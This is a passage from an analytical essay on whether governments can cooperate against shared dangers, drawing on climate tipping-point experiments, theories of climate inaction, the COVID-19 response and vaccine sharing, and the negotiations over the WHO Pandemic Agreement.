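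Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty about a tipping point it takes to undermine cooperation. They put 500 students into groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game. Players bought poker chips, which stood for emissions cuts. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip returned €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips in one version. In the others, a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150 after the players had decided how many chips to buy.

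An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the risk of disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, less than it costs, so the buyer does better to leave it to someone else. The model predicts that cooperation will collapse once the range is wider than about 16 chips.

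| Threshold (chips) | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that made certain of safety | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results in the table fit that prediction closely. The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups had any chance, and it was 7%.

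The real climate is on the bad side of this line. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets could tip at a carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million. Better science could narrow that range. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether narrowing such a range late would help. They had 240 people play a version of Milinski's game in groups of six, with the threshold set at $120 in one condition and somewhere between $0 and $240 in the others. Halfway through, some groups learned that the range had narrowed.

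When the threshold was certain, 90% of groups paid in at least $120, compared with 30% when it stayed uncertain. With a warning that narrowed the range to $108–132, the share was 70%, but with ten groups in each version, this increase could be due to chance. A vaguer warning made little difference. Even after the precise warning, only 20% of groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although that was $22 of each player's $40.

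### An experiment with future generations

Much of the harm from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born and cannot reward anyone today for preventing it. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) modeled this problem with a game in *Cooperating with the future*. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five players, but the current players gain nothing from the refill. If they take more, later players get nothing.

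When players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of ten units, but the rest took enough to ruin most of the pools. Only four of the 18 games that reached a second group of players still had a pool, and none did by the fourth group.

Hauser and colleagues then had players vote on how much each would take, and applied the median vote to all five. All 20 pools survived for as long as the games lasted. Three moderate players could now overrule two greedy ones, and more players (88%) chose moderation once they knew nobody could take advantage of them. Far fewer pools survived under partial voting, where the vote bound only three of the five players. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol.

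Voting also works when the threshold is uncertain. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023), some players knew only that the threshold lay between 30 and 50 units, and groups that voted still protected the pool. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which groups cooperated less when elected representatives decided for them. Countries negotiate through representatives at climate summits, and they have never agreed to let a majority bind the rest.

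### What can small games show about states?

An experimenter can change one condition and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real treaty. The games are therefore good evidence that certainty about a threshold, or a binding vote, can change how people behave. But the stakes were small. Players in Balmford and colleagues' study could earn a bonus of at most $1, and those in Barrett and Dannenberg's could lose €15. The players also spent their own money and knew the rules in full, whereas a government spends the money of people who disagree about whether it should pay at all.

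The experimenters built the incentive to free ride into the rules of these games. The results can therefore show how people act when they face that incentive, but not whether it is what holds governments back. Milinski, however, is convinced that the games capture the basic interaction at climate summits, according to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*

### Distributive conflict at home

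In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that free riding mostly does not explain slow climate action, and that the evidence for it is weak for such an influential theory. They think climate policy depends mainly on distributive conflict, the struggle within each country between those who would gain from the policy and those who would lose. Coal miners and steelmakers may oppose it, for example, while wind companies and towns that flood support it. On this view, a government acts when the supporters are stronger.

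Aklin and Mildenberger argue that if the free-riding theory is right, governments will do more when others do more, less when others do less, and very little until a treaty restrains free riders. Using policy data, archives and interviews with people involved, they conclude that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and with or without such a treaty.

Several episodes fit this account. Finland, Sweden and Norway taxed carbon in 1990 and 1991, before any climate treaty existed. The EU opened its carbon market in 2005 even though the United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after parties that had campaigned against it won an election. Other countries' policies had changed little in those two years.

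Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that the free-riding theory does not imply either prediction. The 20-country example supports them on the first prediction. A country that makes the effort loses 0.9 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to match them. For the second prediction, suppose that a country's first few cuts cost only 0.05 each. It will make those cuts without any treaty, because it gets 0.1 back for each one. A country that acts alone may therefore still be free riding, by stopping far short of what would be best for everyone.

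This defence is logically sound, but it makes the theory harder to test. If free riding is compatible both with countries acting alone and with countries ignoring each other, then the record of who acted and when is only weak evidence for the theory. *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2023) replied that the theory's defenders still lack evidence.

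Experiments on public opinion suggest that fear of free riders may not be voters' main concern. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries on how people react when another country promises to cut emissions only if others do the same. Only unconditional promises raised support for more ambitious climate action. People who mainly feared free riders should have liked the conditional promise, since it guards against them. But governments negotiate treaties, and they may care more about free riders than their voters do.

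Distributive conflict better explains why Australia reversed its policy and why Sweden taxed carbon decades before most countries did, while free riding better explains why nearly every country does less than would be best for the world. The two can also reinforce each other. In the 20-country example, a cut that costs a coal company 1 brings its own country only 0.1, so opponents have ten times as much at stake as supporters. If the country kept the whole benefit, supporters would have 2 at stake and might well win.

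In a third account, *Catalytic cooperation*, Hale (2018) argues that climate action has been slow mainly because too few countries have a reason to start. Cutting emissions often benefits the country that does it, for example through cleaner air, and early action makes later action cheaper. Suppose that in the 20-country example each unit of effort also gives the country making it cleaner air worth 0.5. That raises the country's return to 0.6, which is still less than the unit's cost of 1. But if a few enthusiastic countries act anyway and bring the cost down to 0.55, every country will want to act, even without a treaty to stop free riders. Hale's account fits the history of solar power, which a few governments subsidised until it was cheap enough for others to buy. It fits less well where clean technology is still expensive, as in steel and aviation.

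### How much did fossil fuel companies matter?

Conflict over who gains and loses from climate action is uneven because those who would lose know it. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, points out that the costs fall mainly on fossil fuel producers. They can pass these costs on to customers or lobby to prevent climate policies. Billions of people would benefit, but most have too little at stake to organise.

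Companies had good information about the danger. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared projections made by scientists at the oil company Exxon between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed, and found that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate. During much of that period, Exxon publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

The sociologist Robert Brulle (2018) counted more than $2 billion spent on lobbying the US Congress over climate bills from 2000 to 2016. Fossil fuel companies, utilities and transport companies outspent environmental groups and the renewable energy industry by about ten to one. These figures don't show how much the lobbying influenced Congress, and some of these companies lobbied in favour of bills.

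In 1997, before the Kyoto negotiations, American industry groups ran a $13 million advertising campaign that told viewers the treaty was "not global" and would not work. The groups complained that developing countries would free ride. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted those countries. Senators may have sincerely worried about free riding, or they may have used it as a respectable reason to protect industries in their states. Either motive would explain the vote, which is one reason scholars find the two theories hard to separate.

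Lobbying explains slow climate action better in the United States than in the world as a whole. Emissions in China and India grew mainly because hundreds of millions of people there became richer and used more energy, most of it from coal.

### Do people underestimate each other's support?

Many people want more climate action than they are getting. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. In it, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and 89% wanted their governments to do more. But when asked how many others in their country would give 1%, people guessed 43% on average, according to Our World in Data. People underestimated this share in every country.

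Underestimating other people's willingness to act could slow climate action, because many people contribute only if they expect others to. The players in Hauser and colleagues' game behaved this way when they took less under a binding vote. If voters and politicians wrongly believe that most people are unwilling, they may not try.

Other surveys find a smaller or less consistent gap. *Regional variation in social norm nudges* asked 7,191 people in the EU about the bloc's climate goals. On a five-point scale, average support for the less ambitious goals was 3.83, and people guessed 3.68. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* asked people in 11 countries to guess how many people believe that humans are the main cause of climate change. People guessed too low in seven countries and too high in the other four, including by 17 percentage points in China. The size and direction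 of the gap seem to depend on the question.

Promises made in a survey are also not binding. Many people who want their governments to do more will still vote against a higher fuel tax or choose a party for other reasons. Underestimating public support may have delayed climate policy somewhat, but the cost of the policies and the strength of their opponents explain the delay better.

### What this means for premise (3)

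The free-riding account is the best support for premise (3), but it supports only a narrower version. On this account, cooperation is weak because of incentives, so it should be weak wherever the outcome depends on everyone's total effort and nobody can punish those who hold back, and it should improve when those conditions change. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, eight of ten student groups avoided disaster when they knew the threshold exactly, but when the threshold was uncertain by a range of 20 chips or more, none of the 30 groups contributed enough to be sure of avoiding it. A fixed inability to cooperate cannot explain both results.

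If distributive conflict was the main cause, the climate record is better evidence of whether governments can overrule people who profit from a danger than of whether countries can cooperate. Being unable to overrule them still shows a weak ability to coordinate. In that case, similar trouble would be likely with any danger that makes money for a powerful industry, even one that a country could deal with alone. But some countries can also make progress without waiting for a treaty.

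Hale's account is the strongest challenge to premise (3). If early action makes later action cheaper, a slow start is normal, and progress in the first decades of climate policy is a poor predictor of progress in the next ones. But this argument applies only to dangers that leave enough time for costs to fall.

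## How well did governments respond to COVID-19?

Governments had only weeks to act on COVID-19, compared with decades for climate change, and most responded poorly in the first few. They then funded vaccines that were developed faster than any before, but shared them so unevenly that a year after the first doses, less than 4% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated.

### The warnings before 2020

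Experts expected a pandemic, though nobody knew which virus would cause it. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up after the West African Ebola epidemic, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Governments had already revised the International Health Regulations after SARS to require every country to be able to detect and contain outbreaks.

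The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), which WHO appointed to review the response, found that preparedness lacked funding and stress tests in many countries. Governments had already recognized the danger and signed rules for dealing with it, so this was mainly a failure of execution.

Britain had also prepared for the wrong pandemic, according to the July 2024 first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry led by the former judge Heather Hallett. The country's plan, written in 2011, was for influenza. Planners did not think anyone could stop influenza from spreading, so they put little into mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. Several Asian countries used these measures to hold back COVID-19 in its first months.

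### The lost month

Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed an unusual cluster of pneumonia in late December 2019. Police reprimanded one of them for warning colleagues, and officials did not confirm until 20 January 2020 that the virus passed from person to person. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. WHO declared one, its highest level of alarm, on 30 January, when fewer than 100 people outside China had tested positive.

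The panel judged these procedures much too slow for a new respiratory virus. WHO's member governments had written them, so the slowness was a failure of agreement. The governments had also given WHO no power to make anyone act on a declaration, and for the next month too many of them chose to "wait and see". UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* quotes the panel calling February 2020 "a lost month".

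Free riding explains little of that delay. A country that cuts its carbon emissions gets only a small share of the benefit, but one that keeps out a virus protects its own people first. Governments had a strong selfish reason to act in February and needed no treaty to do so, but most still waited. Some doubted the virus would cause large outbreaks in their countries. Others were unwilling to accept a sure economic loss to prevent harm they could not yet see at home.

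The panel concluded that the pandemic had been preventable, based, according to the Harvard Gazette (2021), on the low death toll in several countries that acted immediately after the declaration. Those countries show that a government could protect its own population, but they are weaker evidence that the world could have stopped the virus. It was already spreading undetected in Italy and Iran by February, and a few countries that failed to contain it would have kept the pandemic going.

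### Britain's late decisions

Britain had developed a reliable test by January 2020, but it had too little coordinated laboratory capacity and halted widespread community testing by March, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, which reports the inquiry's findings of November 2026. As a result, ministers had little idea how far the virus had spread. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired none of February's emergency meetings, and government activity slowed over the school holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

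On 16 March 2020 the UK government advised people to keep their distance and to stay at home if anyone in the household was ill. It ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late" and finds that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. With infections doubling every few days, modelling suggested that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48%.

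In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the national statistics watchdog, criticised the inquiry's executive summary for saying that modelling had "established" that estimate. It had also learned from Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who gave the evidence, that the model assumed earlier dates for the voluntary measures of 16 March as well as for the lockdown. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, longstanding critics of lockdowns, argued that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding on timing, which rests on all the evidence the inquiry heard.

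The 23,000 figure supports acting a week earlier through some mix of advice and compulsion, but it cannot show how much of the gain required compulsion. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the inquiry thought lockdown might have been avoidable if voluntary steps had begun before 16 March.

The delays of autumn 2020 are harder to excuse, because by then ministers knew what the virus could do. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October. Northern Ireland's divided executive chose four weeks of restrictions after advice that it needed six. England relied on weak measures until its second national lockdown began on 5 November. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly, and its cases grew more gradually. All four governments then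 failed to act on the more transmissible Alpha variant until infections reached a critical level, although the inquiry considers that such a variant was entirely foreseeable.

These governments had a warning, scientific advice and the legal power to act, but they did not decide to accept the downsides of acting. They learned from this, and when the Delta variant arrived in spring 2021, all four delayed reopening so that more people could get vaccinated first.

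### How many people died?

Official counts of COVID-19 deaths are too low, because many people died without being tested and many countries don't record every death. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number expected in a normal year. If a country usually has 100,000 deaths a year and has 115,000 in 2020, its excess is 15,000. The figure includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it falls if restrictions prevent deaths from influenza or traffic accidents.

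Estimates of excess deaths are weakened by uncertain baselines and missing records. WHO first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany for 2020 and 2021, then cut the figure to 122,000 after correcting its projection of normal deaths. For India it estimated 4.7 million, about ten times the official count of COVID-19 deaths, and India's government rejected the figure. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) cites a WHO estimate that around 40% of the world's deaths in 2020 went unregistered. Where there are no records, researchers use models to estimate excess deaths.

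The table compares the official count with estimates from WHO, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and Watson and colleagues. The Watson estimate relies partly on a model by *The Economist* and leaves out China.

| Estimate | Period | Deaths (millions) | Range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official COVID-19 deaths | 2020–2021 | 5.4 | – |
| WHO, excess deaths | 2020–2021 | 14.9 | 13.3–16.6 |
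| IHME, excess deaths | 2020–2021 | 18.2 | 17.1–19.6 |
| Watson and colleagues, excess deaths | to 8 December 2021 | 18.0 | 17.6–18.5 |

The true death toll was therefore about three times the official count. Deaths continued to mount in 2022, and when WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, its director-general said at least 20 million people had died.

### Buying vaccines before anyone knew they worked

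A company developing a vaccine normally tests it on a few people and then on thousands, applies for approval, and only then pays for large-scale production. Most of the waiting protects the company from losing money on a vaccine that could fail at any stage.

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, removed much of the wait for a vaccine by taking over the financial risk. It chose candidates that used three different technologies and paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose the money and the doses would be wasted. The large trials still took place, each with about 30,000 volunteers or more.

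Moderna received public money for development and an order for 100 million doses. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech paid for their own American trials, but were promised $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine.

Backing several candidates made success much more likely. If each of the six had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance of all six failing would be 0.7⁶ ≈ 12%, leaving an 88% chance of at least one vaccine. The chances were not actually independent, since most of the candidates targeted the same protein on the virus, but backing several still improved the odds. A vaccine that ended the pandemic even a few months sooner was worth far more to the United States than the roughly $18 billion the programme cost. This meets Barrett's condition B₁ > C, under which one country has reason to pay for something that benefits everyone.

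Britain approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020 and gave the first dose outside a trial six days later. Hallett, in *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, counts the vaccines among the pandemic's success stories. The speed also owed a good deal to luck and earlier work. Scientists had spent years studying SARS, MERS and mRNA, the genetic material that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use. The new virus turned out to be a fairly easy target, unlike HIV, for which governments have spent far longer looking for a vaccine without finding one.

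### How many lives did the vaccines save?

Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, or 14.4 million if the official death counts are right. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved*, estimated 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. Their estimate is lower even though it covers almost four years.

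The gap comes mainly from how Watson and colleagues estimated deaths without vaccines. They used the deaths in each country to infer how easily the virus was spreading there, then reran the year with the same behaviour and no vaccines. But people mixed more freely in 2021 partly because they had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, many would have stayed at home and governments would have kept restrictions for longer, so some of the 31.4 million deaths in the model's no-vaccine scenario would not have happened. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they made no adjustment because nobody can predict how people would have responded.

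Assumptions about how deadly the virus was also matter. Ioannidis has long argued that infection was less deadly than most epidemiologists believed, which would leave fewer deaths for a vaccine to prevent. Vaccinated people also protect others by infecting fewer of them, but this explains much less of the gap. In the model by Watson and colleagues, 15.5 million of the 19.8 million people saved were saved by their own vaccination.

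*Estimated number of deaths directly averted in people 60 years and older* (Meslé, Brown and colleagues, 2021), a European study, used a simpler method. It started from the weekly deaths reported by 33 countries and estimated how many more there would have been without the vaccines' protection. It found that vaccines had saved 469,000 lives (range 130,000 to 734,000), about half of the deaths expected without that protection. Because the method uses the epidemic's actual size, it avoids the very large hypothetical waves behind the highest estimates, but it also misses any wave that vaccines prevented.

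The figure of 19.8 million is best read as the number of deaths if people had behaved as they did in 2021 but had no vaccines. Fewer people would probably have died. Even the lowest estimate implies a very large benefit. HealthDay (2025) reports it as one death averted for every 5,400 doses, which at $20 a dose is about $108,000 per life saved.

### Export bans and missed targets

Countries were competing for medical supplies before vaccines existed. In March 2020 France requisitioned masks and Germany banned exports of protective equipment, and by late April the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories with export bans or restrictions on medical goods. Each ban kept supplies at home, but together the bans made it harder for every country to buy what it did not produce.

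Rich countries ordered vaccines early and from several companies, since nobody knew which vaccine would work, and Canada ordered enough for several times its population. COVAX, the scheme for supplying poorer countries, raised its money later and depended heavily on one Indian manufacturer, the Serum Institute. When the Delta variant overwhelmed India in spring 2021, the Indian government held back the institute's exports until November. In May 2021, the Independent Panel called on the richest countries to donate a billion doses (Medical Xpress, 2021).

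COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in the countries it supported by the end of 2021, and WHO wanted every country to reach 40%. Watson and colleagues found that in early December, 41 countries were short of the first target and 96 were short of the second. By then high-income countries had fully vaccinated 69% of their people, and low-income countries 3.6%. Watson and colleagues blame vaccine hoarding, manufacturers that broke their contracts with COVAX, and deliveries of doses close to their expiry date. Many people also refused vaccines that were available.

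Watson and colleagues estimated that meeting the COVAX vaccination target would have saved 157,000 more lives, and that meeting the WHO target would have saved 599,000 more. Meeting the WHO target would have increased the number of lives vaccines saved worldwide by only 3%, but it would have more than doubled the number saved in low-income countries. Their model adds doses without taking them from anyone, so it doesn't show how many lives rich countries could have saved by sending doses meant for their own young adults to older people elsewhere.

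Governments failed to share vaccines fairly. They endorsed the principle of fair access but never bound themselves to give up doses, and the doses they did promise arrived late. Of everything in the COVID-19 record, this failure best fits the free-riding explanation, because each government's voters gained from keeping doses at home.

### Why did some countries do so much better?

In October 2019, the first Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how prepared they were for an epidemic. The United States came first and Britain second, and both later had more COVID-19 deaths per person than most rich countries.

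*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to explain such surprises. It compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, using infection estimates that allow for missing tests and unreported deaths. It first adjusted for conditions that governments can do little about in a crisis, such as climate, altitude, income and the age of the population. It then tested 28 other factors, one at a time, to see which were associated with fewer infections or with fewer deaths among the infected.

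Preparedness scores, the number of hospital beds and health spending were not correlated with how well countries did against COVID-19. Burundi and the Dominican Republic, for example, scored poorly on preparedness but did comparatively well. Countries where more people trusted the government had fewer infections, and countries where more people thought that "most people can be trusted" had fewer still. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by 40%.

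The study compares whole countries over a single period and was not designed to find causes, so the link between trust and infections may not be causal. Trust tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high, so it may be a proxy for either. Some of the surveys also date from the pandemic itself, when a good response could have raised trust. Adjusting for geography and income left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained, and trust in other people accounted for 16.5%. Trust had no measurable association with the share of infected people who died.

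Other studies only partly agree. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower mortality where social trust was higher. But *Fear of COVID-19 is associated with trust, subjective numeracy* cites a study of 127 countries that found fewer deaths where people had more trust in government, but more deaths where they had more trust in each other, perhaps because trusting people wrongly assumed that anyone ill would stay at home. In 2023, a team that included one of the preparedness index's developers found that countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths after a fuller adjustment for age, though the United States remained an exception.

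The finding on trust is still plausible, because it matches the climate experiments, in which most people contributed when they expected others to. Wearing a mask or staying at home is a small contribution of the same kind.

New Zealand and Peru show how little a strict policy can achieve without the means to carry it out. Peru locked down on 16 March 2020, nine days before New Zealand, and closed its borders. By the end of 2021, Peru had recorded more than 200,000 COVID-19 deaths among 33 million people and New Zealand about 50 among 5 million, which made Peru's recorded death rate about 600 times as high.

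The governments of Peru and New Zealand both saw the danger and decided to act in time, but Peru's failed to carry out its response effectively. About seven in ten Peruvian workers had informal jobs and could not stop working for long. Many households had no refrigerator, so people kept going to crowded markets, and others queued at banks for emergency payments. Hospitals ran out of oxygen. Peru also relied on antibody tests, which miss most infections in the early days, when people are most contagious. New Zealand could pay people to stay at home, trace almost every case and quarantine everyone who arrived, and as a remote island nation it had few arrivals to check.

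Isolation and money do not fully explain why some governments did better than others. Taiwan, a short flight from mainland China, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It had set up a command centre and quarantine rules after suffering from SARS in 2003, and it recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

Keeping the virus out only gives a government time to prepare. New Zealand vaccinated most adults before it let the virus spread in 2022, and it had fewer than 3,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of that year. China had kept infections lower than almost anywhere and had two years to prepare for an eventual reopening, but when it dropped its restrictions in December 2022, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.9 million excess deaths there in two months.

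### Did restrictions do more harm than good?

Other critics think governments failed by doing too much. In the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, the scientists Martin Kulldorff, Sunetra Gupta and Jay Bhattacharya called for "focused protection", shielding older people while everyone else lived normally and built up immunity through infection. They had a point about age. In the study by Bollyky and colleagues, the age of the population alone explained 47% of the variation between countries in how deadly an infection was. Closing schools did serious harm to children, who were at little risk from the virus.

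Excess deaths do not measure those costs. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) reviewed 42 studies and found that pupils had lost about a third of a school year's learning. The UK inquiry defends the March 2020 lockdown but says it left "lasting scars", especially on children. In October 2026 the inquiry found that restrictions on visiting care homes had done "immense" harm (Marsden 2026, *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*).

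Critics also doubt that lockdowns saved many lives. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke pooled studies of spring 2020 and estimated that lockdowns in Europe and the United States had reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 3%. But Seth Flaxman and colleagues (2020) credited restrictions with preventing 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May of that year. They assumed that only government action slowed the virus, so they credited restrictions with the effect of precautions that frightened people were already taking. The economists' estimate understates the effect of restrictions because it rests mainly on comparisons between stricter and less strict places, rather than with places that had no restrictions at all. Other researchers have also objected to their choice of studies.

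Critics of lockdowns often cite Sweden, which relied mostly on advice and kept schools open for younger children. By the summer of 2020 its death rate from COVID-19 was about ten times Norway's, yet over the three years to the end of 2022 its excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe. An official Swedish commission concluded that relying on advice had been broadly right, but that the government should have acted earlier and more forcefully in February and March 2020. Swedes tend to trust the authorities and can often work from home, so the same advice might have achieved less in a country like Peru.

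Focused protection had a practical weakness because older people depend on younger ones. Care workers brought the virus into English care homes even during the national lockdown. Critics can answer that the government never seriously tried to protect the homes, and the inquiry's finding that social care was an "afterthought" supports this.

The best argument for the restrictions of 2020 is that vaccines were coming. People who avoided infection until spring 2021 could be vaccinated before they caught the virus, so a delay was enough to save many of their lives. That argument is much weaker for rules that continued after older people had been vaccinated, and it was never strong for long school closures.

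If the critics are right, the response was still a bad one, so premise (2) of the pessimistic argument stands, but premise (3) loses support. Governments closed schools, borders and businesses within weeks of one another, at enormous expense. The critics think these were the wrong measures, but taking them showed that governments were able to act against a shared danger.

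## Did governments prepare for the next pandemic?

Governments' actions since 2021 are a test of whether societies act after a disaster to prevent the next one. By 2021, COVID-19 had killed millions of people, and governments knew another pandemic could follow. They have since tightened the international health rules and written a new treaty. But the treaty is not in force, preparedness is underfunded, and the United States has left WHO.

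### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member governments vote, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. The agreement will be legally binding on the countries that ratify it, but most of its duties are loosely worded. For example, it requires each country to plan how to prevent pandemics and detect new diseases, "subject to the availability of resources" and in line with its own law (WHO, 2025).

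The wording is especially weak on export bans and vaccine hoarding, where governments let each other down during COVID-19. In the full text ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), governments merely "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary. In the next pandemic they must "consider" setting aside some of their vaccines for other countries, so a government could comply with both provisions while doing very little.

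According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), the last point in dispute was technology transfer, which means helping manufacturers elsewhere to make a vaccine. Some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary, and others wanted stronger obligations. The final text promotes transfer "as mutually agreed", and a footnote defines that phrase as willingly undertaken.

Countries that break the WHO pandemic agreement face no punishment under it, because the body that reviews compliance must be "non-punitive". The text also rules out any WHO power to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans, a power some opponents had feared it would create. Like the Paris Agreement, it places few demands on its members in the hope that many countries will join.

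Drug companies would take on the firmest commitment. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. It would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices, and WHO would distribute the supplies according to need. Low-income countries have about a tenth of the world's people, so a fifth of early production would have made a great difference to them in 2021, provided that the main manufacturers had taken part.

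### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The 20% rule depends on an annex that governments have not finished. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement will then take effect only after 60 countries ratify it, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

The annex would set up a system for Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, or PABS. Countries where a new disease appears would quickly share samples of the pathogen and its genetic sequence, which companies need to develop tests and vaccines. In return, those countries would get a share of the products. Many of the countries likely to supply samples are poor, and they fear they would share the samples and then be among the last to get vaccines.

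In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments settled the dispute in 2011 with a scheme for sharing influenza viruses. Such agreements are therefore possible, but this one took four years and covers only influenza.

Talks on the new annex began in July 2025 and missed their first deadline. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that on 22 May 2026 the Assembly extended them by a year. The main dispute is over when a company has to commit. More than 80 countries have proposed standard contracts that would tie access to a pathogen to enforceable duties from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries object to imposing full contracts on everyone from the earliest stages of research, which they say would slow the work, burden small companies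 and encourage people to get pathogens outside the system.

The Africa Group and the EU have also proposed different designs. Under the Africa Group's plan, samples and data would stay with the countries or regions that provided them, and a manufacturer would have to sign a contract with WHO to get access. The EU's plan would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with different conditions for different users.

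Even the list of diseases is in dispute. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes a complaint from developing countries that some rich ones want samples of pathogens that could cause smaller emergencies, but will not promise medicines for those emergencies. Many rich countries also want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Others want time to assess the risk first, since a virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger to people. (Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which campaigns on the developing countries' side.)

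James Love, who runs the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, thinks access to samples gives poorer countries little leverage, because a company can often get the same virus from another country or read its sequence in a public database. He suggests that governments enforce sharing when they authorise or buy a vaccine, since a manufacturer cannot avoid that step (Love 2026, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*). Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

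COVID-19 supports Love on this point. Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days without a sample of the virus. But Love's alternative relies on governments with large drug markets, including the rich countries that have resisted strict contracts.

Each side in this dispute wants something the other has, and they disagree about how much to give in exchange and who must deliver first. Free riding doesn't describe this very well, because in the 20-country climate example each country does best by contributing nothing. Such disputes can last for years and still end in a deal. Governments still aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If ratification then takes about 11 months, as it did for the Paris Agreement, the treaty will take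 effect in 2028, eight years after the pandemic began.

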